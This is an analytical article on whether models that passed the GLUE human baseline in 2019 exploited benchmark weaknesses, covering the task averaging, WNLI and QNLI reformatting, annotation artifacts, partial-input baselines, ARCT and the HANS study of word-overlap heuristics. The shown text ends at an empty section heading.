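# Did surpassing GLUE show benchmark weakness rather than language understanding?

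## What the GLUE score measured and how systems passed the human baseline

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a set of nine English-language tasks for testing computer systems that process text. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind released it in April 2018, along with a website that grades submissions and ranks them by average score. At first no system scored above 69 out of 100. In June 2019 a Microsoft system reached 87.6, half a point above the estimated score for ordinary people, and two more systems scored higher still by the end of July.

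Researchers disagreed about whether those systems had learned something real about English or had found weaknesses in the tests. Three claims are often conflated in that debate: that the test data had flaws, that the models used those flaws, and that the models understood nothing. Each needs its own evidence, since a person can accept the first and reject the last. All three depend on what was included in the average that made up the GLUE score.

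### Nine tasks, one average

Four of the nine tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* gives an example in which the premise is "President Trump landed in Iraq for the start of a seven-day visit" and the hypothesis is that the president is on an overseas visit. The correct label is entailment. The label would be contradiction if the hypothesis were that he spent the whole week in Washington, and neutral if it were that he met the Iraqi prime minister, because the premise neither implies nor rules out that meeting.

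Two large crowdsourced datasets dominate work on NLI. SNLI has about 570,000 pairs, with premises taken from photo captions. MNLI has 393,000 training pairs, with premises from ten kinds of source, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. Of the two, only MNLI is scored in GLUE, but *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) recommended SNLI as extra training material. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses in both datasets, and their habits left annotation artifacts, patterns of wording that can reveal the label.

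The other three NLI tasks are smaller or more unusual. RTE combines sentence pairs from a series of annual competitions. The organisers adapted QNLI from a question-answering dataset, and a system must decide whether a given Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a given question. WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of hand-written pronoun puzzles. In one puzzle, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, where "they" refers to the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

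In the remaining five tasks, a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a line from a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether two news sentences (MRPC) or two questions from the website Quora (QQP) mean the same thing. It also rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5 (STS-B).

The GLUE score is the unweighted mean of the nine task scores, so WNLI, with 146 test items, counts as much as MNLI, with 20,000. Where a task has two metrics, the organisers average them first. Some tasks use metrics other than accuracy. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, on which uninformed guessing scores zero. QQP and MRPC combine accuracy with F1, which balances the share of a system's "same meaning" answers that are correct against the share of true matches it finds.

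### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The systems that passed the human baseline in mid-2019 were all trained in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict missing words in a very large amount of unlabelled text. Most of these systems built on Google's BERT, released in October 2018. Its developers selected 15% of the word pieces in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on labelled examples of one task until it produces that task's labels. A leaderboard entry therefore usually used several models to cover GLUE's nine tasks. For RoBERTa, the top system of July 2019, the developers fine-tuned separately for each task and combined the answers of five to seven models on each.

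### Where the human 87.1 came from

GLUE had no human score until February 2019, four months after BERT scored 80.5. Nangia and Bowman (2019) produced one in *Human vs. Muppet* by hiring crowdworkers. Each worker read short instructions and practised on 20 examples, with the answers available to check. Workers had to get at least 65% right to continue, a threshold that was deliberately low. Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI), had five workers label each one, and took the majority vote. Scored like any other submission, the resulting labels received an average of 87.1.

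Nangia and Bowman called this human baseline a conservative estimate, with reason. Linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3 on CoLA, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also had 20 practice examples for QQP, while BERT had 364,000 training pairs. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 examples per task, its average fell to 70.7, and it scored below the crowdworkers on QQP and MRPC, where the fully trained version had beaten them. The samples are also small, and on 500 items, chance alone moves a score of 92% by about a point either way.

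They also looked only at the items on which all five workers agreed. There the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Picking items by human agreement favours humans. They scored BERT on the same items to help tell whether workers had disagreed because the instructions were unclear or because the sentences were hard for anyone. BERT had learned the labelling conventions from thousands of examples, so unclear instructions should not have hurt it, and removing the items they affected should help people more. That is roughly what happened, and on MRPC and QNLI BERT went from leading the crowdworkers to trailing them slightly.

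### The crossing

On 24 May 2019 the best GLUE score was 83.9. According to Microsoft (2019), its system MT-DNN first passed the human baseline on 6 June, with a score of 87.6. MT-DNN is a network built on BERT and trained on many tasks together. By early July XLNet, a rival pretrained model, had scored 88.4. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) cited that score in *SuperGLUE* when they declared GLUE no longer suitable for measuring progress. RoBERTa led the leaderboard on 25 July with 88.5, as Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) reported in *RoBERTa*.

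A gain of 3.7 points in 13 days is odd for a benchmark meant to reward general ability. Microsoft said the main cause was a new method for WNLI, which raised the score on that task from 65.1 to 89.0. Because GLUE averages nine tasks, this added 2.7 points to the overall score. The improvement amounts to about 35 more correct answers on WNLI's 146 pronoun puzzles. Seven more mistakes on those puzzles would have put MT-DNN back below the human baseline.

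The table compares the crowdworkers' scores with RoBERTa's. Where a task has two metrics, the figure is their mean. The last column is the difference divided by nine, which is the amount the task adds to or subtracts from RoBERTa's lead. Liu and colleagues printed only one metric for some tasks, so the missing figures come from later copies of the leaderboard in *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) for QQP and *ANNA* (Jun, Jang and colleagues, 2022) for MRPC and STS-B.

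| Task | Training examples | Crowdworkers | RoBERTa | Effect on RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 66.4 | 67.8 | +0.16 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 97.8 | 96.7 | −0.12 |
| MRPC (paraphrase, news) | 3,700 | 83.55 | 91.05 | +0.83 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 7,000 | 92.65 | 92.05 | −0.07 |
| QQP (paraphrase, Quora) | 364,000 | 69.95 | 82.25 | +1.37 |
| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 92.4 | 90.5 | −0.21 |
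| QNLI (question and answer) | 108,000 | 91.2 | 98.9 | +0.86 |
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 93.6 | 88.2 | −0.60 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 634 | 95.9 | 89.0 | −0.77 |
| Average | | 87.05 | 88.49 | +1.44 |

RoBERTa outscored the crowdworkers on CoLA, MRPC, QQP and QNLI, though its CoLA lead was small and would disappear if it were compared with the linguistics students instead. The crowdworkers scored higher on the other five tasks, narrowly on SST-2 and STS-B and by more on MNLI, RTE and WNLI. They therefore did better on three of the four inference tasks, all but QNLI, and these are the tasks closest to what "understanding" suggests.

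Nearly all of RoBERTa's lead over the crowdworkers comes from QQP, where it scored 90.2 on accuracy and 74.3 on F1, against their 80.4 and 59.5. That difference adds about 1.4 points to its lead in the average score. On the other eight tasks, RoBERTa averages 89.3 and the crowdworkers average 89.2.

The human figure on QQP is also the least trustworthy of the nine. Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, and they had no access to the material its makers had used. A worker could correctly judge whether two questions meant the same thing and still be marked wrong for not knowing Quora's standard for duplicates. On the items where all five workers agreed, BERT's F1 lead shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9. The models may have had some real advantage, but most of the original lead looks like knowledge of one dataset's conventions.

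WNLI made a larger difference. If RoBERTa had scored 65.1 on that task, the score for always answering "not entailed", its average would have dropped from 88.5 to about 85.8, well below the human baseline. BERT and every other leading system scored exactly 65.1 on WNLI until the spring of 2019.

RoBERTa was still much better than BERT at these tasks. WNLI accounts for about a third of the eight-point gain, and RTE, where accuracy rose from 70.1 to 88.2, accounts for another quarter. On the development sets, used to check models before submission, single RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning beat BERT by 90.2 to 86.6 on MNLI and by 86.6 to 70.4 on RTE. RoBERTa kept BERT's basic design, but its developers trained it for longer and on ten times as much text. The claim that models overtook people, however, depends on a few weak parts of the average.

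### Ranking answers and reformatting pronouns

Two of the tasks in the table needed special treatment before systems could compete on the leaderboard. As GLUE defines QNLI, a system sees one question and one sentence and answers yes or no. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MT-DNN, turned this into a contest. Their system gives each candidate sentence *A* a relevance score Rel(*Q*, *A*) for the question *Q*, and training raises the probability of the one sentence *A*⁺ that holds the answer:

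P(*A*⁺ | *Q*) = exp(Rel(*Q*, *A*⁺)) / Σ exp(Rel(*Q*, *A*′))

where the sum runs over all the candidates for that question. The system no longer has to decide whether a sentence is good enough to count as an answer. It only has to find the best of a group that is known to contain one. On the development set of the original QNLI data, plain BERT scored 90.5, and the same pretrained network with ranking scored 96.1.

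The GLUE organisers replaced their first release of QNLI in January 2019 because systems could solve it as a ranking task, which was easier than the yes-or-no classification they had described. On the new version, MT-DNN's advantage over BERT shrank to half a point, 92.9 to 92.4. Teams still found ways to use ranking. In *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), the Microsoft team trained a ranker on the old data and a yes-or-no classifier on the new, then merged the two models' results on the test set. The RoBERTa team also used ranking for its leaderboard entry, while conceding that doing so "significantly simplifies the task".

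On QNLI, RoBERTa scored 94.7 on the development set with plain classification and 98.9 on the test set with ranking. Using the lower score reduces its GLUE average by about half a point, to around 88.0, which is still above the human baseline. This estimate is rough because one score comes from a single model and the other from an ensemble. The human QNLI score of 91.2 also comes from the original test set, and BERT gained 1.6 points when it moved to the new one. These differences inflate RoBERTa's lead over humans on QNLI, but they don't account for its passing the overall baseline. The rules of SuperGLUE, the successor benchmark, forbid systems that share information across separate test examples.

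For a year, no system could do WNLI at all. It had only 634 training pairs. Many training sentences reappeared in the development set with a different hypothesis and the opposite label, so a model that memorised its training data did worse than chance there. Several teams concluded that the task was broken. Nangia and Bowman disagreed, because crowdworkers scored 95.9. They took the systems' failure as a sign that neural networks cope badly with little data and no simple cues.

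Vid Kocijan and colleagues made the first progress in May 2019. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), they fine-tuned BERT on additional pronoun puzzles, many of them generated automatically, and scored 74.7. Microsoft scored 89.0 with an ensemble that, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), combined Kocijan's word-prediction method with a measure of similarity between the pronoun and each candidate. The RoBERTa team replaced GLUE's sentence pairs with a reformatted version of the same data that marks the pronoun and the phrase it might refer to. They used a separate program to extract other noun phrases from the sentence, then trained the model to score the right phrase above the rest. This changed the task from judging whether one sentence follows from another to choosing which phrase the pronoun refers to.

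Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) later measured the effect of such a change of format in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*. Using SuperGLUE's version of the puzzles, they held the pretrained model fixed and varied only how they posed the problem. Validation accuracy rose by 21.1% for RoBERTa and 10.5% for BERT when the model chose among several phrases with its own word-prediction layer instead of making a yes-or-no decision about one. They wrote that extracting candidates brings large gains "without significantly changing the reasoning ability of the model".

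The jump from 65.1 to 89.0 does not show that models acquired a great deal of common sense in the spring of 2019, nor did the old score show that they had none. In the same experiments, an ensemble of the best yes-or-no RoBERTa models scored 80 on the test set, and RoBERTa beat BERT when both used the better format. Better pretraining and a better question format each contributed to the 2.7 points that the jump added to the GLUE average.

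### The diagnostic set

GLUE also came with a test that does not count towards the average. Its organisers wrote 1,100 NLI examples by hand and tagged each with the feature of language it tests, such as negation, quantifiers or world knowledge. In the first sentence of one pair, the speaker has never seen a hummingbird that was not flying; in the second, the speaker has never seen a hummingbird. The wording is nearly identical, but the second sentence entails the first and not the reverse. The organisers checked that a classifier given only the hypothesis did no better than chance on this set.

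GLUE's diagnostic set is scored as a correlation, where zero is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six language-technology researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. The best system reported in *SuperGLUE* scored 0.42, and models did worse than chance on some features, such as sentences with "or". RoBERTa later scored 0.49. Expertise does not explain the gap, since crowdworkers later scored 0.77 on a version with two labels instead of three. For this test, each team used the classifier it had trained for MNLI. RoBERTa was within two points of people on MNLI but far behind them on the diagnostic sentences, which experts had built to isolate particular features of meaning. The organisers warned that results on hand-picked examples reveal little about performance on ordinary text, so the low score is evidence only about those features.

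Because systems had little room left to improve on GLUE, its organisers created SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks, including RTE and the Winograd puzzles. At launch, people scored 89.8 and the best BERT-based baseline scored 71.5. By early January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had passed the human score on SuperGLUE too, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

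## Answering from part of the question: annotation artifacts

An NLI system is supposed to compare two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. In 2018 several research groups found that, for much of the standard data, a simple program could often work out the label from the hypothesis alone, because crowdworkers had left cues called annotation artifacts in the hypotheses. Researchers look for artifacts with a partial-input baseline, a model trained on only part of each example, such as the hypothesis, and check how far it scores above guessing. A high score shows that the data contain cues, but not that a model trained on both sentences depends on them. Much of the later debate was about that difference.

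### How workers' habits gave away the labels

To build SNLI, researchers showed each worker a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Researchers built MNLI the same way, using other kinds of text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of what workers tended to do. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis replaces these people with a vaguer count, "at least three people". The neutral one adds a purpose, that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction adds a "not", so that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

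All three labels are right, but when thousands of workers use the same few methods, their wording starts to predict the label. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" become signs of entailment, purposes and modifiers such as "tall" of neutral, and "nobody" and "no" of contradiction. "Sleeping" is also a sign of contradiction, because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. Length is another cue, since half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments.

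The instructions given to workers probably made these artifacts worse. SNLI's guidelines included an example about two dogs running through a field, in which the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors" and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". Many of the sentences workers then wrote also mentioned animals, outdoor scenes or purposes.

To measure how much these cues reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. They gave it only the hypotheses, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly. On MNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%. The second set draws on kinds of text absent from the training data. Always choosing the most common label scores about 35%.

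### Easy and Hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into Easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard items, which it had not. They retrained three leading NLI systems of the time on both sentences and scored them on each group. The best, DIIN, scored 77.0% on all of MNLI's first test set, 87.6% on the Easy items and 64.1% on the Hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

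The 23.5-point gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A system that ignored the premise and followed the same cues as fastText would get every Hard item wrong. DIIN got nearly two thirds of them right, so it must have used the premise on many of them. Hard items may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues. A contradiction without a "not" can depend on a finer point of meaning. Items with doubtful labels are also likely to end up in the Hard set, since a label that doesn't fit the sentence is difficult to predict from it. Human scores on the Hard items would have helped separate these effects, but Gururangan and colleagues did not report any.

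One hard item in *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with labels. In the premise, a bare-chested man fits his head and arm into a toilet seat. In the hypothesis, a gentleman "with no chest hair" wrangles his way through one. The SNLI label is entailment. The item counts as hard because "no" is a cue for contradiction and "his way" is a cue for neutral. But a bare chest can be hairy, so neutral is arguably the right answer, and a careful reader who gave it would be marked wrong.

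The same team tested models from the GLUE period on Gururangan's Hard items for SNLI. The smaller version of RoBERTa scored 82.7% on them and 91.7% on the full test set, compared with 72.7% and 86.5% for DIIN. Better pretraining therefore reduced the shortfall on Hard items from about 14 points to 9 but did not remove it.

They also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They deleted every SNLI training item whose hypothesis contained a phrase that predicted one label more than 70% of the time, then trained an older system called ESIM on the remaining 44% of the data. For comparison, they also trained ESIM on a random selection of the same size. The version trained on the random selection scored 97.2% on test items whose cues pointed to the right label and 64.2% on items whose cues pointed to a wrong one. The version trained without the cue-bearing items scored 88.2%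 and 68.8%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 19.4. ESIM had clearly been using the cues, though the remaining gap could come from weaker cues or from items that really are harder.

### Ten datasets and a new kind of writer

Other NLI datasets share this weakness with SNLI and MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it scored higher than always guessing the most common label would. The largest proportional gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which workers had been asked to write hypotheses. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for the most common label, and 55.5% on MNLI, compared with 35.5%.

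On the other four datasets, the network did no better than always guessing the most common label. One was DPR, a set of pronoun puzzles similar to those in WNLI. A DPR premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis repeats it with "dogs" in place of "they". The hypothesis contains nearly everything needed to solve the puzzle, but the network still scored 49.95%. This suggests the wording has no easy cues, but it also shows that the network couldn't solve the puzzles.

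Dataset size may explain part of the pattern. The four datasets without a gain have about 10,000 pairs or fewer, while the six with a gain have at least 25,000. A partial-input baseline can fail because the data contain no artifacts or because it had too few examples to learn from.

Not every gain comes from a flaw. In a dataset called SPR, the network correctly rejected the hypothesis that a campaign was sentient. Anyone could do that without a premise, and Poliak and colleagues accepted that such background knowledge is a legitimate part of understanding language. In another dataset, FN+, the makers created pairs without entailment by swapping single words in a sentence. This often made the sentence ungrammatical, and the network apparently used the bad grammar as a cue.

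Stronger models find more cues. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) repeated this test on three of GLUE's scored tasks. RoBERTa-large reached 59.7% on MNLI from hypotheses alone and 90.1% from both sentences. Cues in the hypothesis could explain much of the MNLI score, but it is hard to see how they could explain the other 30 points. On RTE, one sentence alone gave 56.3%, only slightly above the 52.7% from always choosing the most common label.

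QQP, the task of judging whether two Quora questions match, supplied most of RoBERTa's lead over people on GLUE. Given only one of the two questions, RoBERTa was still 77.7% accurate, compared with 63.2% for always choosing the most common label. GLUE's crowdworkers, who read both questions, scored 80.4%. The comparison is rough because the items were different, but it is another reason to distrust the human score on QQP.

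Language models now write some of the data that crowdworkers used to write, and they leave stronger cues to the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. BERT scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written equivalent. A simple classifier using only ten well-chosen words passed 60% on each of the three models' datasets. GPT-4 often contradicted captions by putting people in a swimming pool, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs.

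Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. A dataset can have accurate labels and still contain strong cues, so checking labels does not find artifacts. The experiment used unfiltered output from 2023 models, whereas many dataset makers filter what a model writes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) traces SNLI's cues to negation, generalisation and unverifiable additions, much as Gururangan and colleagues had, and proposes adding counterexamples written by a language model. Those counterexamples need their own partial-input test before anyone trains on them.

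### BERT and the argument task

The sharpest fall in a score came on a task outside GLUE. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018), known as ARCT, each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. A system must choose between "other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "all other search engines redirect to Google". The first is correct, because the second would make the reason support the opposite claim. People averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%.

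BERT's best run scored 77%. That surprised Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, because the task seems to need knowledge of the world that nobody had given BERT. They suspected cues in the warrants, and measured each cue *k* as follows, where *n* is the number of items:

- Applicability, α(*k*), is the number of items in which *k* occurs in one warrant but not the other.
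- Productivity, π(*k*), is the share of those items in which the warrant with *k* is the correct one.
- Coverage, ξ(*k*) = α(*k*)/*n*, is the share of all items to which the cue applies.

With two warrants to choose from, any cue with a productivity above 50% is worth following. The strongest single-word cue was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% over the whole dataset. Workers wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to make the right one. Adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence, which probably explains the pattern.

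But "not" alone can't explain BERT's score. A system that picks the warrant with "not" wherever the cue applies, and guesses elsewhere, has an expected accuracy of ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2. That is 57% over all the data and 51.5% on the test set, where productivity (π) was only 52% and coverage (ξ) 77%. If BERT used only cues, it must have used others, or combinations of them.

To find out, Niven and Kao trained BERT with parts of the argument missing. They ran each version with 20 random starting points.

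| What BERT received | Test set | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | Original | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Warrants only | Original | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | Original | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | Original | 50.3 | 73.2 |
| Claim, reason and warrants | Balanced | 50.5 | 53.3 |

BERT scored 71% from the warrants alone, though without a claim or reason there is no argument to complete. Niven and Kao then added the four points gained with the reason and the two gained with the claim to reach 77%, and concluded that cues accounted for the entire score. That sum is not convincing, because it compares the best of 20 runs, and on 444 test items chance alone moves a score by about two points either way. The median scores fall when the reason or the claim is added to the warrants. Training was also unstable. The training set had only 1,210 items, and five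 of the 20 full-input runs failed to learn the task.

The balanced test set is much better evidence. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, if the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so cues in the warrants alone no longer help. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its median was 50.5%. A system that gives the same answer to both versions of an argument scores exactly 50%, so BERT's choice of warrant seems to have depended very little on what the claim said.

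Niven and Kao wrote that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair judgment of these fine-tuned models, but it goes too far as a claim about what pretrained models can learn, because training had rewarded the cues and offered few examples of anything else. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) skipped fine-tuning and checked which version of each argument a model assigned a higher probability. On balanced ARCT, BERT scored 51.7% and RoBERTa 59.9%, so RoBERTa tended, at least slightly, to assign higher probability to arguments that made sense.

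Branco, Branco and colleagues found in *Shortcutted Commonsense* (2021) that RoBERTa averaged 81.5% after fine-tuning on the balanced data. They were not reassured, because RoBERTa did nearly as well with part of the input missing. Niven and Kao had already noticed that training on negated copies lets BERT exploit patterns that link claims to warrants. Still, a high partial-input score is ambiguous here, because someone who knows only that the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" can legitimately pick the right warrant without the reason.

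### Whether full-input models ignore the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) objected to reading too much into these baselines for NLI in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They argued that a model trained on examples full of giveaways might still learn to do the task properly, provided the examples also contained everything needed. The only way to find out is to test the model that received the full input.

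They chose items that a simple model had answered correctly from either part of the input or loose word counts, since these were the most likely to contain cues. Then they rewrote the context so that the correct label changed while the sentence containing the cue stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox in a lush green field, contradicts it. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that uses only the hypothesis would still predict contradiction.

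They made 600 such edits, half of them to SNLI items and half to a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The smaller version of RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data, got about 75% of the related task right. Its accuracy on the SNLI items depended on how the label had changed:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
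| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

These figures average 73%, which a model that ignored the premise could not reach. The average is still well below the 91% that RoBERTa scored on the ordinary SNLI test set, so the cues may have misled it at times. RoBERTa scored only 42% on neutral items that became entailments. Neutral hypotheses often contain an added detail, and RoBERTa may have kept treating that detail as a sign of neutral even when the new premise confirmed it. With only 50 items of each kind, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 56%.

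Elazar and colleagues tested for the same problem in more models and on tasks that GLUE scores, with less reassuring results. They took pairs that a model had labelled as related, for instance as entailment or contradiction, and replaced one text with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset. For MNLI, the correct label then becomes neutral, which they confirmed by hand on 50 pairs. They counted how often the model changed its answer. On RTE and QQP, every model they scored did so at least 97% of the time. On MNLI, the rate ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%, though the lowest came from a model that had hardly learned the task. The larger RoBERTa changed its answer 69.8% of the time, so in about three cases out of ten it still predicted entailment or contradiction when the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis.

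The two studies may have reached different conclusions because they used different kinds of premises. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises were about the same subject as the hypothesis, which random premises usually are not. MNLI's training data contain no random pairs, because workers wrote each hypothesis for its premise. A model could therefore learn to use relevant premises without learning what to do with irrelevant ones.

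Elazar and colleagues closed most of that gap simply by adding mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to the training data of T5-large, a Google model. The share of answers it changed in the swap test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI's ordinary development set stayed at 89.3%. Two models can therefore have the same MNLI score and differ greatly in how much they depend on the premise. Elazar and colleagues also pointed out that a model would pass the swap test easily if it judged entailment by how many words the two sentences share, because random pairs share few words.

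## Testing for wrong rules with counterexamples: the HANS study

Partial-input baselines cannot detect a model that judges entailment by counting shared words, because the model has to read both sentences. Its rule is a heuristic, meaning a rule that gives the right answer on most examples in a dataset but is not valid in general. Unlike an annotation artifact, it is a wrong way of comparing two sentences. Researchers detect such heuristics with a challenge set, a collection of examples on which the suspected rule gives wrong answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a widely used challenge set for NLI called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

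### Three rules that MNLI rewards

HANS targets three heuristics:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
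- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept", but the artist may have been awake.

The rules are nested. Every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of the premise's own words.

A model trained on MNLI could learn these rules because they usually give the correct label on the training examples they apply to. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The correct label was entailment in 2,158 of these pairs and something else in 261, so the lexical overlap rule is right 89% of the time. The subsequence rule is right in 1,274 cases and wrong in 72, and the constituent rule is right in 1,004 and wrong in 58.

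Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the word-overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning that a dropped negation means contradiction, and still rely on word overlap everywhere else.

### Four models on 30,000 sentence pairs

HANS consists of 30 templates, ten for each heuristic. Five produce pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer, and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. For example, one template where the heuristic fails produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, so half of the 30,000 hypotheses follow from their premises.

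The researchers chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise, because books can't read. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the template needs. It would be unfair to expect a model to recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" if its training data contained "believed" only with a simple object.

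They then trained four systems on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical parse of each sentence, and BERT is pretrained. HANS has only two labels, so they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
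|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models did very well on examples where the heuristics give the right answer. On examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer, nine of the twelve scores are below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

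BERT isn't guessing on HANS, although its average of about 55% is close to what guessing would give. A system that always answers "entailment" gets all the entailed pairs right and all the others wrong, for an average of exactly 50%. A coin toss would have the same average, but its errors would be spread over both labels. A HANS result that gives only the average therefore leaves out the most useful information, which is the accuracy on each label.

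BERT also failed more often on some sentence types than on others. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". It scored 39% on conjunctions, sometimes recognising that "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail that the presidents saw the tourists. When a sentence contained a word like "if" or "unless", BERT rejected the inference to the clause which that word introduced about half the time, but it never rejected the inference to the other clause. For example, it concluded from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" that the doctors resigned.

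These results are strong evidence that BERT treated matching words as a sign of entailment, but they don't show that this produced its 84% score on MNLI. A strict rule that predicts entailment only when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis would apply to just 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs. A looser rule, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, could affect many more examples, but HANS does not measure how many.

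### How people did

McCoy and colleagues checked whether people could judge HANS sentences, since HANS would be a poor test if its sentences were too strange. They gave a sample to crowdworkers and excluded the 105 who missed any of ten easy control questions, which left 95. Those workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored on MNLI, though the MNLI figure comes from majority votes, which are usually more accurate than individual answers. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

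The crowdworkers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones. Their errors, unlike the models', did not lean towards entailment. People do sometimes make the same mistake as BERT, but they don't seem to follow the rule generally. In an earlier psychology experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin.

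### Adding counterexamples to the training data

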